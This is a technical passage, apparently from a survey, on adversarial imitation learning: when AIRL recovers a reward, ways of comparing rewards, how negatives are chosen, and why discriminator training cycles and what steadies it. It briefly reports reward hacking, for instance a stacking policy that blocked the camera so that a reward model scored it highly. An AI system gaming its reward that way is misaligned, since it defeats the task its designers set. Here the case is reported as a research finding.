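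If g could also depend on the action, g = log π_E with h = 0 would fit equally well, and g would again be the advantage. Restricting g to the state forces the shaping into h, but it doesn't correct the errors in an f saved too early. With the novice as the policy, the same calculation gives a difference of 2.76 instead of 1.66, because the errors in f depend only on the state and so end up in g.

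### When g equals the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and *decomposable*. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

A checkerboard shows why the links matter. A robot moves one square at a time and can't stand still, so it alternates between black and white squares. If the black squares have a potential of 1 and the white squares 0, then with γ = 0.8, shaping subtracts 1 from the reward of every black square and adds 0.8 to that of every white one. The changed reward still depends only on the state, but it leads to the same behaviour because no route can avoid either colour. A second robot that can stand still could collect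 the extra 0.8 at every step by staying on a white square. If the first robot could have stood still too, every square would have been linked to its neighbours, and the robot's behaviour would have ruled out the changed reward.

The condition is too weak when outcomes are random. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each one moves a mug to shelf A or shelf B with equal probability. The shelves are linked, but both buttons give the same odds, so we can't infer which shelf the expert prefers from the button they choose. The proof assumes that all states reachable from s must have the same potential, but with random outcomes only the average potential after each action has to be the same. A correct condition is that only a constant potential has, in every state, the same average next value under every action.

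The expert must also be somewhat random. If it never holds the mug, log π_E for holding is minus infinity, and no finite reward explains it. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for imitation, a software library for these methods, states that the expert policy must be stochastic.

Restricting the learned reward to states hurts performance when the true reward also depends on actions, such as through a penalty for effort. On the simulated HalfCheetah, the state-only version of AIRL reached a return of 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert. The two versions' returns were much closer on three other tasks.

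### The changed maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward.

They then ran two larger tests. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall made it go round one side during reward learning and the other side afterwards. In the second, the ant learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. For each version of AIRL, they saved the learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment. GAIL doesn't learn a reusable reward, so they transferred its trained policy unchanged. The scores are average returns under the true reward over five runs.

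| Method | What carries over | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Trajectory version, state-only | Reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action | Reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | Reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The comparison with GAIL is weak evidence about the quality of the two rewards, because GAIL's policy was not trained in the new environment. The two versions of AIRL are a fairer comparison, since they differ only in what g may depend on. The state-action reward led the point back to the route that the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the point did almost as well as with the true reward, and the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The ant's score was still less than half of what it achieved with the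 true reward.

So a learned reward can still work after a large change in the body or the surroundings. But both goals were easy to express as functions of the state, and two simulated tasks aren't enough to show how often this works.

### How much demonstrations can determine

For rewards that may depend on actions, the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data has an exact form. If an expert maximises reward plus entropy in one environment, every reward of the form

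r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

leads to exactly the observed behaviour, where V can be any function of the state. This leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique once V is known, so these numbers are the whole ambiguity.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) gives exact conditions for identifying the reward of a maximum-entropy expert in a deterministic environment. One condition is aperiodicity, meaning the lengths of the loops an agent can travel have no common factor greater than 1. The checkerboard fails it because every loop has an even number of moves.

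Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify another source of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If a reward can depend on the next state, demonstrations determine only its average over the possible outcomes of an action. An action that leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance looks the same as one that always leads to 1. The difference matters only if the odds change, for instance when the reward is reused on a robot with a better grip. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity the intended use can tolerate.

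Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different environment or discount factor can remove the ambiguity. In the mug example, log π_E and the coaster reward of 1.66 explain the first expert equally well, but they lead to different predictions for a more short-sighted expert with γ = 0.5. Under log π_E, the chance of lowering the mug is 75% for any discount factor, while under the coaster reward this second expert would lower it 65% of the time. Observing how often the second expert lowers the mug would therefore show which of the two rewards is wrong.

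Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two experts share a reward and their environments or discount factors differ in a suitable way, either no reward fits both experts or the reward is unique up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a matrix rank test. With |S| states, the two experts have 2|S| unknown values between them, and the matrix of equations linking these values must have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only the constant free. In Amin and Singh (2016), *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which it watches the expert. If it can set the dynamics freely, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover as much of the reward as is theoretically possible.

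These results assume that the learner knows each expert's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this assumption. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that explained both experts perfectly. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. So a wrong guess about how far ahead the experts plan can produce a wrong reward that fits the data perfectly.

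### Criticism of AIRL and two replies

Later researchers often used AIRL as a baseline and reported that it performed poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the complaints into weak imitation, poor reward transfer, and a proof that depends on an overly idealised condition.

To address the last complaint, they replace decomposability with a rank condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, and I the identity matrix. They argue that AIRL recovers the reward when γ is close to 1 and P − I has rank |S| − 1. The rank condition means that there can't be two or more separate regions that the expert never leaves after entering.

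The argument has a gap because P averages over the expert's actions, while the reward can be inferred only from the differences between them. The machine with two identical buttons satisfies the rank condition, yet its operator's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Their counterexample to decomposability also fails when outcomes are certain. It has a middle state that leads to itself or to either of two permanent end states. If a separate action leads to each of these three states, all three must have the same potential, and the original proof holds.

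In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition. They model P as a random matrix and show that, as the number of states grows, exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1. In this model an agent can jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot arm can only move to nearby positions. The authors allow for obstacles, but only around a small number of states. The gap in the rank argument would remain even if the model were realistic.

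Zhang, Zhou and Zhou compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms inside AIRL. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's samples, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. They tested five transfers with five random seeds each. Three were between mazes, and two were from the ordinary ant to one with disabled legs and to one with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Several earlier studies that reported bad transfer had used SAC inside AIRL, so part of the criticism may apply to that combination rather than to AIRL itself.

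The reason SAC does worse is less certain. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou blame the variance of the weights that correct for old experience, but standard SAC doesn't use such weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive an extra term in the recovered reward that comes from SAC's entropy bonus and depends on the training environment. Their explanation is more plausible, because the log-ratio already contains −log π, so SAC counts entropy twice. When f equals log π_E and the policy matches the expert, the log-ratio is zero, but SAC's bonus still pushes the policy to be more random.

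Other methods change the objective used to learn the reward. *BC-IRL Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations. It reports more than twice the success rate of earlier inverse reinforcement learning in difficult generalisation tests. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a learned measure of *empowerment*, roughly how much the agent's actions influence its future states. It reports better results than earlier methods, including in changed environments.

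### Two tests of a recovered reward

The most direct test of whether a learned reward can be reused is to freeze it, discard the policy and train a new one from scratch. The original policy's score isn't enough, because that policy learned from a sequence of discriminators, not just the final one. In guided cost learning's almond-pouring task, for example, a new policy trained on the finished reward did much worse than the original.

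Retraining a policy on the learned reward is a more informative test in a changed environment. Fu, Luo and Levine compare evaluation in the original environment to "testing on your training set", since even a heavily shaped reward can do well there. A low score doesn't prove that the reward is bad, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm may have failed to optimise it. Training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm distinguishes between these explanations. A high score is evidence about the reward only in the states that the new policy visited.

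The other test compares the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Simple subtraction would penalise harmless differences in scale and shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward R with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

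where S, S' and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If R is the true reward plus a shaping term, every potential in that term cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in shaping and positive scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The test requires the true reward, so it can evaluate a method on a task where that reward is known but can't check a reward learned for a task where no one has been able to specify it.

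Gleave, Dennis and colleagues applied both tests to rewards learned in a maze whose layout later changed. Rewards fitted to the true values, or learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, were close to the true reward. AIRL's rewards were much farther from it, including those from the state-only version. New policies trained on AIRL's rewards did well in the original maze and badly in the changed one. This conflicts with the maze results of Fu and colleagues and of Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, where the state-only reward transferred well. The theory allows both outcomes because it describes a discriminator and policy at equilibrium, and a high score in the training maze doesn't show that they have reached it.

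EPIC's result also depends on which transitions go into the correlation. Combining states at random produces some physically impossible transitions, such as a mug jumping across the table in one step. The learned network has never trained on these, and its errors on them raise the distance without affecting any real robot. If the transitions come only from the expert, the distance can be small even though the reward is wrong in the states a new policy will explore.

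## Which policy samples to use as negatives

As the policy improves, its samples become harder for the discriminator to reject. The discriminator learns little from the early random movements because they are too easy to reject, but it can learn from later near misses what still separates failure from success. By the end of training, most attempts succeed, yet the training procedure still labels them negative. Collecting new samples also takes robot time, which makes it tempting to reuse old ones.

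### Reusing old behaviour

GAIL trains its discriminator on each new batch of behaviour and then discards it. DAC stores every step in a replay buffer and draws its negatives from the whole buffer, so its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies from training so far. Importance weights could in principle correct for this by weighting each sample by its frequency under the current policy divided by its frequency in the buffer. But these frequencies are hard to estimate and the weighted updates could have a large variance, so Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out of DAC and found that it worked well without them.

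Suppose that, in the mug example, the replayed negatives are unweighted, with half the buffer coming from the novice and half from a policy that already matches the expert. Holding the mug then makes up 21.9% of the buffer but 6.25% of the expert's behaviour, so its log-ratio is −1.25, while lowering and resting get +0.18. With fresh negatives alone, all three would be 0. The replayed negatives therefore keep pushing the policy away from the novice's habit until it holds the mug less often than the expert does. If the novice supplied only 1% of the buffer, the log-ratio for holding would be −0.05, which hardly matters. The bias is also fairly harmless when the old behaviour was mostly failure, because the policy should avoid it anyway.

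Old negatives also stop the discriminator from forgetting behaviour it has learned to reject. Suppose the policy learns to hover above the coaster, the discriminator learns to reject hovering, and the policy switches to tipping the mug over. If the discriminator now trains only on fresh samples, which no longer include hovering, its score for hovering can drift back up and the policy can return to it. A buffer keeps the hovering samples among the negatives. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses buffers of old reasoning traces, both positive and negative, to broaden a language-model discriminator's data and make the data change less between updates.

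In practice, this saved many steps. GAIL needed 25 million steps with TRPO and about 10 million with PPO, whereas DAC outperformed GAIL on every simulated body within the first million. Singh and colleagues also left out the weights in VICE-RAQ, which needed a few hours of practice on a robot, compared with millions of steps for VICE.

DAC and VICE-RAQ also reuse old experience to train the policy, so not all of this saving comes from the negatives. The two changes can be made separately. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies, replays old samples only for the discriminator and updates the policy from the current batch. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the two changes. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying over 50 design choices. PPO learned much more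 slowly than three algorithms that reuse old experience. The largest possible buffer worked best for the discriminator's negatives.

Replay can make the discriminator slow to react to new behaviour. If a buffer holds a million steps and a new trick has produced a thousand of them, only about one in four batches of 256 negatives will contain an example of the trick. Replay also conflicts with AIRL's discriminator, whose formula contains the current policy's action probabilities and assumes that this policy produced the negatives. Orsini and colleagues found that adding those probabilities significantly hurt performance, mainly because they worked badly with SAC, which learns from old data. In language-model training, Sun and van der Schaar warn that samples from other policies can cause a mismatch that degrades the reward model.

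### When successes count as negatives

In VICE-RAQ, an image stays in the buffer as a negative even after a person has confirmed that it shows a success. It is then a *false negative*, a good sample labelled negative because the policy produced it. False negatives become more common as the policy improves.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the damage in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The discriminator took the instruction and a whole episode as input, and the policy received a reward only at the end of the episode. A diagnostic version used the environment's true reward to remove the policy's successful episodes from the negatives, but the policy itself never received that reward.

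That filter isn't available in a real application, so they also tested making negatives without it, by replacing the instruction in each of the policy's episodes with a different, randomly chosen one. An agent that has walked to the yellow key has probably failed to "pick up a box", so the episode is a correct negative even if it was a success under its original instruction. But a discriminator can sometimes detect the swap at the start of an episode, for example because the room contains no box, and then it learns nothing from what the agent does. So they added a second discriminator, a "done detector", with complete demonstrations as positives and unfinished ones as negatives.

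Each pair in the table gives the success rate with a small set of demonstrations (roughly 2,000, 5,500 and 3,900 for the three tasks), then with a set 64 times as large. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up by location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% / 99.9% | 65.2% / 100% | 26.8% / 99.9% |
| GAIL | 52.3% / 98.7% | 60.4% / 98.2% | 26.9% / 94.9% |
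| GAIL, successes removed from negatives | 99.5% / 99.7% | 98.2% / 99.5% | 66.7% / 97.4% |
| Policy's episodes, swapped instructions | 90.3% / 99.5% | 89.5% / 99.5% | 91.4% / 99.1% |
| The same, with done detector | 98.9% / 99.8% | 96.5% / 99.3% | 98.2% / 99.3% |
| Expert's episodes, swapped instructions | 89.0% / 99.4% | 72.5% / 94.6% | 91.0% / 53.1% |
| The same, with done detector | 99.4% / 99.7% | 93.1% / 96.7% | 96.9% / 99.6% |

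With few demonstrations, removing the successes nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on the first task and more than doubled it on the third. The filter doesn't fully isolate the effect of wrong labels, because choosing which episodes to remove gives the discriminator information about the true reward. Swapped instructions don't use that information and did about as well or better, which makes Żołna and colleagues' explanation more convincing.

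The discriminators in the last two rows never train on the policy's behaviour, yet with the done detector their fixed negatives came close to the best results, which weakens the case for policy negatives. Without the done detector, the policy seems to have exploited the discriminator's errors, and with the large set its success on the third task fell to 53.1%. BabyAI is a small world where a swapped instruction or a shortened episode covers the likely failures, and few robot tasks are that simple.

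### Subtracting the good share

A robot that only ever puts a mug on a coaster has no other instruction to swap in. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, instead treat the policy's samples as *unlabelled*, a mixture of good and bad. Let η be the share of good samples in this mixture, and let D now stand for the probability that a sample is good, whoever produced it. The average loss from calling the policy's samples negative splits into two parts:

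E_policy[−log(1 − D)] = η E_good[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) E_bad[−log(1 − D)].

Only the last term belongs in the loss, and nobody has labelled the bad samples. But the demonstrations are examples of good behaviour, so they can stand in for the good samples. Moving that term to the other side gives

(1 − η) E_bad[−log(1 − D)] = E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

Adding the usual loss for the positives, weighted by η, gives the full *positive-unlabelled* loss:

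η E_expert[−log D] + E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

The subtraction cancels the penalty that the policy's successes would otherwise receive, but the cancellation is exact only if those successes look like the demonstrations. If the robot finds a different but equally good way to place the mug, the loss still penalizes it.

With a neural network, the subtracted term can become so large that the loss falls without limit. Xu and Denil therefore adopt an existing safeguard that stops the difference between the last two terms from falling below zero, or slightly below. It also helps by preventing the discriminator from rejecting everything the policy does. Suppose η is 0.5 and the demonstrations all score 0.99, so that −log(1 − D) is 4.6 for each of them. The same quantity must then average at least 2.3 over the policy's samples, which it does if half of them also score 0.99.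 Which samples get the high scores depends on which ones the network treats as similar to the demonstrations.

The formula needs a value for η, which is usually a guess. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in all the demonstrations and in 40% of the policy's samples. An ordinary discriminator trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and samples gives "on the coaster" a score of 0.71. The next table gives the scores that minimise the positive-unlabelled loss, with the safeguard set at zero.

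| Guess for the good share | Mug on the coaster | Mug elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | Undetermined |

If η, the guessed share of successes among the policy's samples, is too low, part of the penalty on successes remains. If η is too high, the loss subtracts too much, so the discriminator can minimise the loss without giving failures a low score, and the policy can exploit those errors. Xu and Denil saw this pattern on a simulated lifting task. The discriminator rated all trajectories as failures with a low η and as successes with a high one, and 0.5 gave the best policy.

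The correct value of η also rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience (2020)*, which applies the loss to recorded data, also uses 0.5 throughout. If every sample were a success and η stayed at 0.5, a success would score 0.5, the same as under an ordinary discriminator. A replay buffer postpones this problem because the early failures it stores lower the share of successes.

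Xu and Denil tested the loss on a walking task and two robot-arm tasks, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking two cubes, with discriminators that worked from camera images. They used 200 demonstrations for stacking and 50 for each of the other tasks, with five training runs per method. In the walking task, every method produced a policy that walked nearly as well as the expert. In lifting, GAIL worked only with *data augmentation*, meaning random changes to the images' colours and framing. Even then, the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and came close to the expert. It also did much better than GAIL in stacking, but didn't fully solve the task.

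GAIL went wrong because its discriminator memorised its positive examples. As the policy improved at lifting, the discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those held out from training. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted both sets throughout.

The same loss can also train a discriminator to flag states where a reward model trained on scored examples may be unreliable. The scored states serve as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled data, and the system sets the reward to zero wherever the discriminator outputs 0.5 or less. The stacking policy reached optimal performance with this check. Without it, the policy learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, which the reward model scored highly.

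Later evidence for the positive-unlabelled loss is mixed. Orsini and colleagues found that it was the best discriminator regulariser only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. On the four easiest tasks, no regulariser helped much. Setting the share of good samples to 0.7 worked on most tasks. The loss also needed a very low discriminator learning rate in their experiments, which may have put it at a disadvantage in their broader comparisons.

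### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can memorise demonstrations because expert and policy samples usually differ in ways unrelated to the task. If someone recorded the demonstrations in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the discriminator can separate the two by the light. Early in training, the policy's failures are obvious, so the discriminator can rely mostly on those. Once the policy performs well, the lighting is the best remaining clue, and the policy can't change it by placing the mug better. A perfectly accurate discriminator would then give a useless reward, consistent with *TAD*'s observation that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge.

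Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that this happens even in a clean simulation. A robot arm had to learn to lift a red block from 100 human demonstrations, and the researchers then added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. GAIL's discriminator memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The policy's blocks started elsewhere, so it could never look like the expert. GAIL did much better when practice episodes started from the demonstrations' block positions, which confirms that the discriminator had been using those positions.

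TRAIL uses expert and policy examples that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The first ten frames of an episode contain almost no task behaviour, so anything that separates the expert's early frames from the policy's is probably irrelevant. TRAIL trains the discriminator as usual and also checks its accuracy on these early frames. Whenever the accuracy is 50% or more, TRAIL subtracts the objective for the early frames from the main one, which trains the discriminator to stop separating them without anyone having to list the irrelevant features in advance.

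TRAIL also keeps successes out of the negatives by restarting an episode early, once the discriminator's score has exceeded the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Żołna and colleagues gave GAIL the same early stopping for a fair comparison. The table shows the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training. The maximum is 200, one point for each step with the block lifted.

| Method | Lifting | Lifting with two extra blocks |
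|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL with early stopping, no data augmentation | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, no data augmentation | 165 | 10 |

The early frames made no clear difference in the simple task but a very large difference in the task with extra blocks. TRAIL also failed in that second task without data augmentation, so the early frames weren't enough alone. General regularisation can't solve the problem either, because the discriminator has to detect the red block's position from the image and can detect the other blocks' positions in the same way.

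The simple task is also a poor test of a discriminator, because a policy can partly learn it without one. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every policy frame. The policy, which trained partly on the demonstrations as if they were its own experience, still earned about half of TRAIL's reward. With the extra blocks, the policy learned nothing from the same rule.

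TRAIL's early frames can only reveal cues that are present at the start, not later ones such as a human demonstrator's hesitations. In text, length and formatting can be the same kind of cue as the extra blocks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge language-model agents, includes negatives that can't be identified from such surface features. Some are high-scoring records of an agent's work with one small fault added, such as an outdated constraint.

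### Freshness, difficulty and correct labels

Recent methods differ mainly in how they get difficult negatives with correct labels. *RobotAPO* (2026), which trains models to generate videos of robots, perturbs successful videos to make near misses. *CounterAlign* (2026) combines an observation from one demonstration with the instruction and actions of another. It keeps only combinations that are similar enough to be plausible, and gives them to the discriminator as unlabelled data because some may be correct. These constructed examples can be difficult from the start of training, but they contain only the mistakes that the designer's procedure can produce.

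Filtering the policy's real samples keeps them relevant but needs an extra source of labels. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a 2025 language-model method, AIRL-S, that trains its reward model on reasoning filtered for correctness, which requires a way to check the answers. A label that is correct for a whole attempt can still be wrong for parts of it. For example, a robot that drops a mug at the last moment may have gripped it perfectly. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) therefore looks for the points where a failed demonstration departs from successful strategies and applies the penalty there. It uses recorded failures, but the same problem arises with a policy's own attempts.

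Correcting the labels isn't always worth the trouble. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that an agent performs worse than the expert for the overwhelming majority of training, so its behaviour can reasonably be treated as negative. This is a good argument while successes are rare. If the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, 5% of fresh negatives have the wrong label, but at 90% success, 90% do. A buffer filled evenly while success rose steadily from 0 to 90% would have 45% wrong labels. Including old samples therefore makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes the negatives easier to distinguish from expert behaviour.

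Choosing the policy's highest-scoring samples as negatives makes the labels worse. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the discriminator is good. The top-scoring tenth of the samples then consists mostly of successes, and training on them as negatives teaches the discriminator to reject the goal. AGILE, an earlier method that Żołna and colleagues discuss, leaves the highest-scoring states out of the negatives. This avoids labelling successes as negatives, but it also leaves out any behaviour that has fooled the discriminator, such as hovering just above the coaster. Because both get high scores, the designer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a person's answer, an exact checker or a swapped instruction.

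## Why the two-player training is unstable and what steadies it

Training can fail to converge even when the negatives are difficult and correctly labelled. Each discriminator update changes the policy's reward, and each policy update changes the samples that the discriminator has to reject. Either network's loss can rise just because the other has improved, so the training curves are harder to read than in supervised learning, where a falling loss usually means progress.

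### Four ways training goes wrong

A discriminator can become so accurate that it gives every policy sample a D near 0. Suppose a near miss gets D = 0.001 and a random flail gets 0.0001. Under −log(1 − D) their rewards are 0.0010 and 0.0001, so the policy gains almost nothing by turning the flail into a near miss. Under log D the rewards differ by 2.3, but scores like these may be unreliable even when the discriminator classifies almost perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar weakness. If the expert always puts the mug at the exact centre of the coaster and the policy always puts it to the right of that point, they have no positions in common, and the divergence is at its maximum of 1.386 whether the policy misses by a centimetre or a metre.

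A discriminator that learns too slowly or has too little capacity outputs about 1/2 for everything, so its reward is also flat. An untrained discriminator can make the policy worse. When Orsini and colleagues started training from a cloned policy instead of a random one, its performance usually dropped quickly because the first updates relied on a randomly initialised discriminator and value network. Starting from the cloned policy brought very little overall gain in most environments.

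Training can also cycle. The policy corrects one fault, overshoots into another, and returns to the first after the discriminator has adapted.

Finally, the policy can collapse onto a few of the expert's behaviours. In the earlier bottle example, the expert goes left or right equally often. If the policy always goes left, the best discriminator gives "left" a D of 1/3. It would give "right" a high reward, but the policy never receives that reward because it never goes right. If the policy then switches entirely to the right, the scores reverse and the policy starts to cycle between the two sides.

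| Failure | Discriminator accuracy on new samples | Learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator wins outright | Near 100% | Flat, or unrelated to the task | Stays low |
| Discriminator too weak | Near 50% | Flat | Stays low |
| Cycling | Rises and falls | Rises and falls | Rises and falls, even after reaching the expert's level |
| Collapse | Steady, above 50% (75% in the bottle example) | Steady | Can be high |

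The discriminator's accuracy is 50% both when imitation succeeds and when the discriminator has learned nothing, so its curves can't distinguish the two. The true return can, but it can't be plotted for a real task without a reward function, so somebody has to watch the robot. A collapsed policy can still earn a high true return, so detecting collapse requires comparing the states that the policy and the expert visit.

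### The simplest game that cycles

Suppose the expert always sets the mug down at position 0, the centre of the coaster, and the policy sets it down x centimetres to the right. The discriminator gives a position z the score −yz, where the slope y is its only parameter. The expert's score exceeds the policy's by xy, so the discriminator changes y to increase xy, and the policy changes x to decrease it. With simultaneous gradient steps of 0.1, the updates are

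new x = x − 0.1y, new y = y + 0.1x.

At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1.01^50, or 1.645, in 100 steps.

If the mug starts 1 centimetre to the right and the slope starts at 0, then after 16 steps the mug is almost exactly in the centre, but the slope has reached 1.08 and keeps pushing the policy to the left. After 32 steps the mug is 1.17 centimetres to the left, and after 63 steps it has completed one circle and is 1.37 centimetres to the right. With steps a tenth as large, the circles grow by only 5% over 1,000 steps, but the circling continues. If the two players take turns, as they do in GAIL, the circles stop growing but never shrink.

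Now subtract a penalty of y²/2 from the discriminator's payoff. Its update becomes

new y = 0.9y + 0.1x,

and the distance shrinks by a factor of about 0.954 per step on average. The mug overshoots the centre by only 0.2 centimetres, and after 100 steps less than 1% of the original distance remains. The equilibrium stays where it was, because the penalty is smallest at y = 0.

The ordinary classification loss already contains some damping of this kind. Near D = 1/2, a state-action pair with expert frequency p, policy frequency q and log-odds u contributes

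(p − q)u/2 − (p + q)u²/8

to the discriminator's objective, apart from a constant. The second term works like the penalty. In the mug game it almost disappears, because the score at the centre is always 0 and the score at the policy's position approaches 0 near the equilibrium. Damping is therefore weakest when the expert's data is concentrated in a few places and the discriminator can still tilt its scores around them.

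### What each regulariser constrains

The slope y is the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, so y²/2 is a simple *gradient penalty*. The usual version for neural networks measures the slope at points between expert and policy samples and penalises its squared difference from a target of 1. Other versions use a target of 0.

Limiting the slope also helps when the discriminator could otherwise separate the policy's samples from the expert's perfectly. If the score can change by at most 1 per centimetre, a mug 1 centimetre off-centre can score only 1 below the expert's, while a mug a metre away can score 100 below. The near miss then still gets a higher reward. The largest gap this limit allows between the expert's average score and the policy's is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one would have to move the policy's samples to turn them into the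 expert's. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that training on this distance can improve stability.

A gradient penalty adds computation, because training has to differentiate through a derivative. It also blurs real boundaries. If the mug falls once it is a millimetre past the table's edge, the score can drop by only 0.1 over that millimetre. The slope also depends on the units of the input, so a penalty that suits positions in centimetres may be far too strong or too weak for positions in metres.

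*Spectral normalisation* limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any input. With common activation functions, this keeps the whole network's slope at or below 1 everywhere, not just at sampled points, and it takes little extra computation. The limit is crude, though, and if several layers each shrink most inputs, the discriminator can become too insensitive to guide the policy.

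The *variational discriminator bottleneck*, which Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper of that name, instead limits the information that reaches the discriminator. An encoder turns each sample into a noisy code, and the discriminator receives only the code. The training objective penalises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the codes and a fixed bell curve, with a weight that adjusts automatically to keep the divergence near a chosen target. The effect resembles blurring the mug's position. If the blur has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, even the best discriminator classifies only 69% of samples correctly when the policy is 1 centimetre off, and 99% when it is 5 centimetres off. D therefore changes gradually as the policy improves. The method requires an extra network and a choice of target, and it loses any detail smaller than the blur. *A Comparison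 of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a remedy for an imbalance between the policy and the discriminator.

The designer can also slow the discriminator with a lower learning rate, fewer updates, or a rule that skips updates while its accuracy is high, an approach that some language-model systems use for their judges. This is easy to implement, but the reward then lags behind the policy. In the extreme, the discriminator becomes a frozen classifier whose errors the policy can exploit.

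Another option is to change the formula that converts D into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model write new formulas by combining and altering existing ones. They trained a policy with each candidate, measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's, and kept the best formulas for the next round. The final formula came from a search on one small arcade game. On other games and simulated bodies, it did better overall than the rewards of GAIL and AIRL and two other standard formulas, averaged over 16 runs each. The formula need not correspond to any divergence, so it lacks the theoretical guarantees that come with one.

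### What half a million training runs found

Most of these remedies come from papers that test one change with everything else fixed. Orsini and colleagues instead varied the choices together, because the best value of one can depend on another. They first trained more than 120,000 agents, choosing values for 57 settings at random for each. They then removed the clearly bad options and trained more than 250,000 further agents with 43 settings still varying. Every task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. Five of the ten tasks involved running or walking. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail, with both human and machine-made demonstrations for the door and the hammer.

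The score for each option, such as a particular regulariser, was the 95th percentile of performance among all agents that used it. This is roughly the best result somebody could expect from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Performance was the true return averaged over training, so it favoured fast learners. The score shows how well an option can work after tuning, but not how often it fails, and it doesn't directly measure how much the return oscillates.

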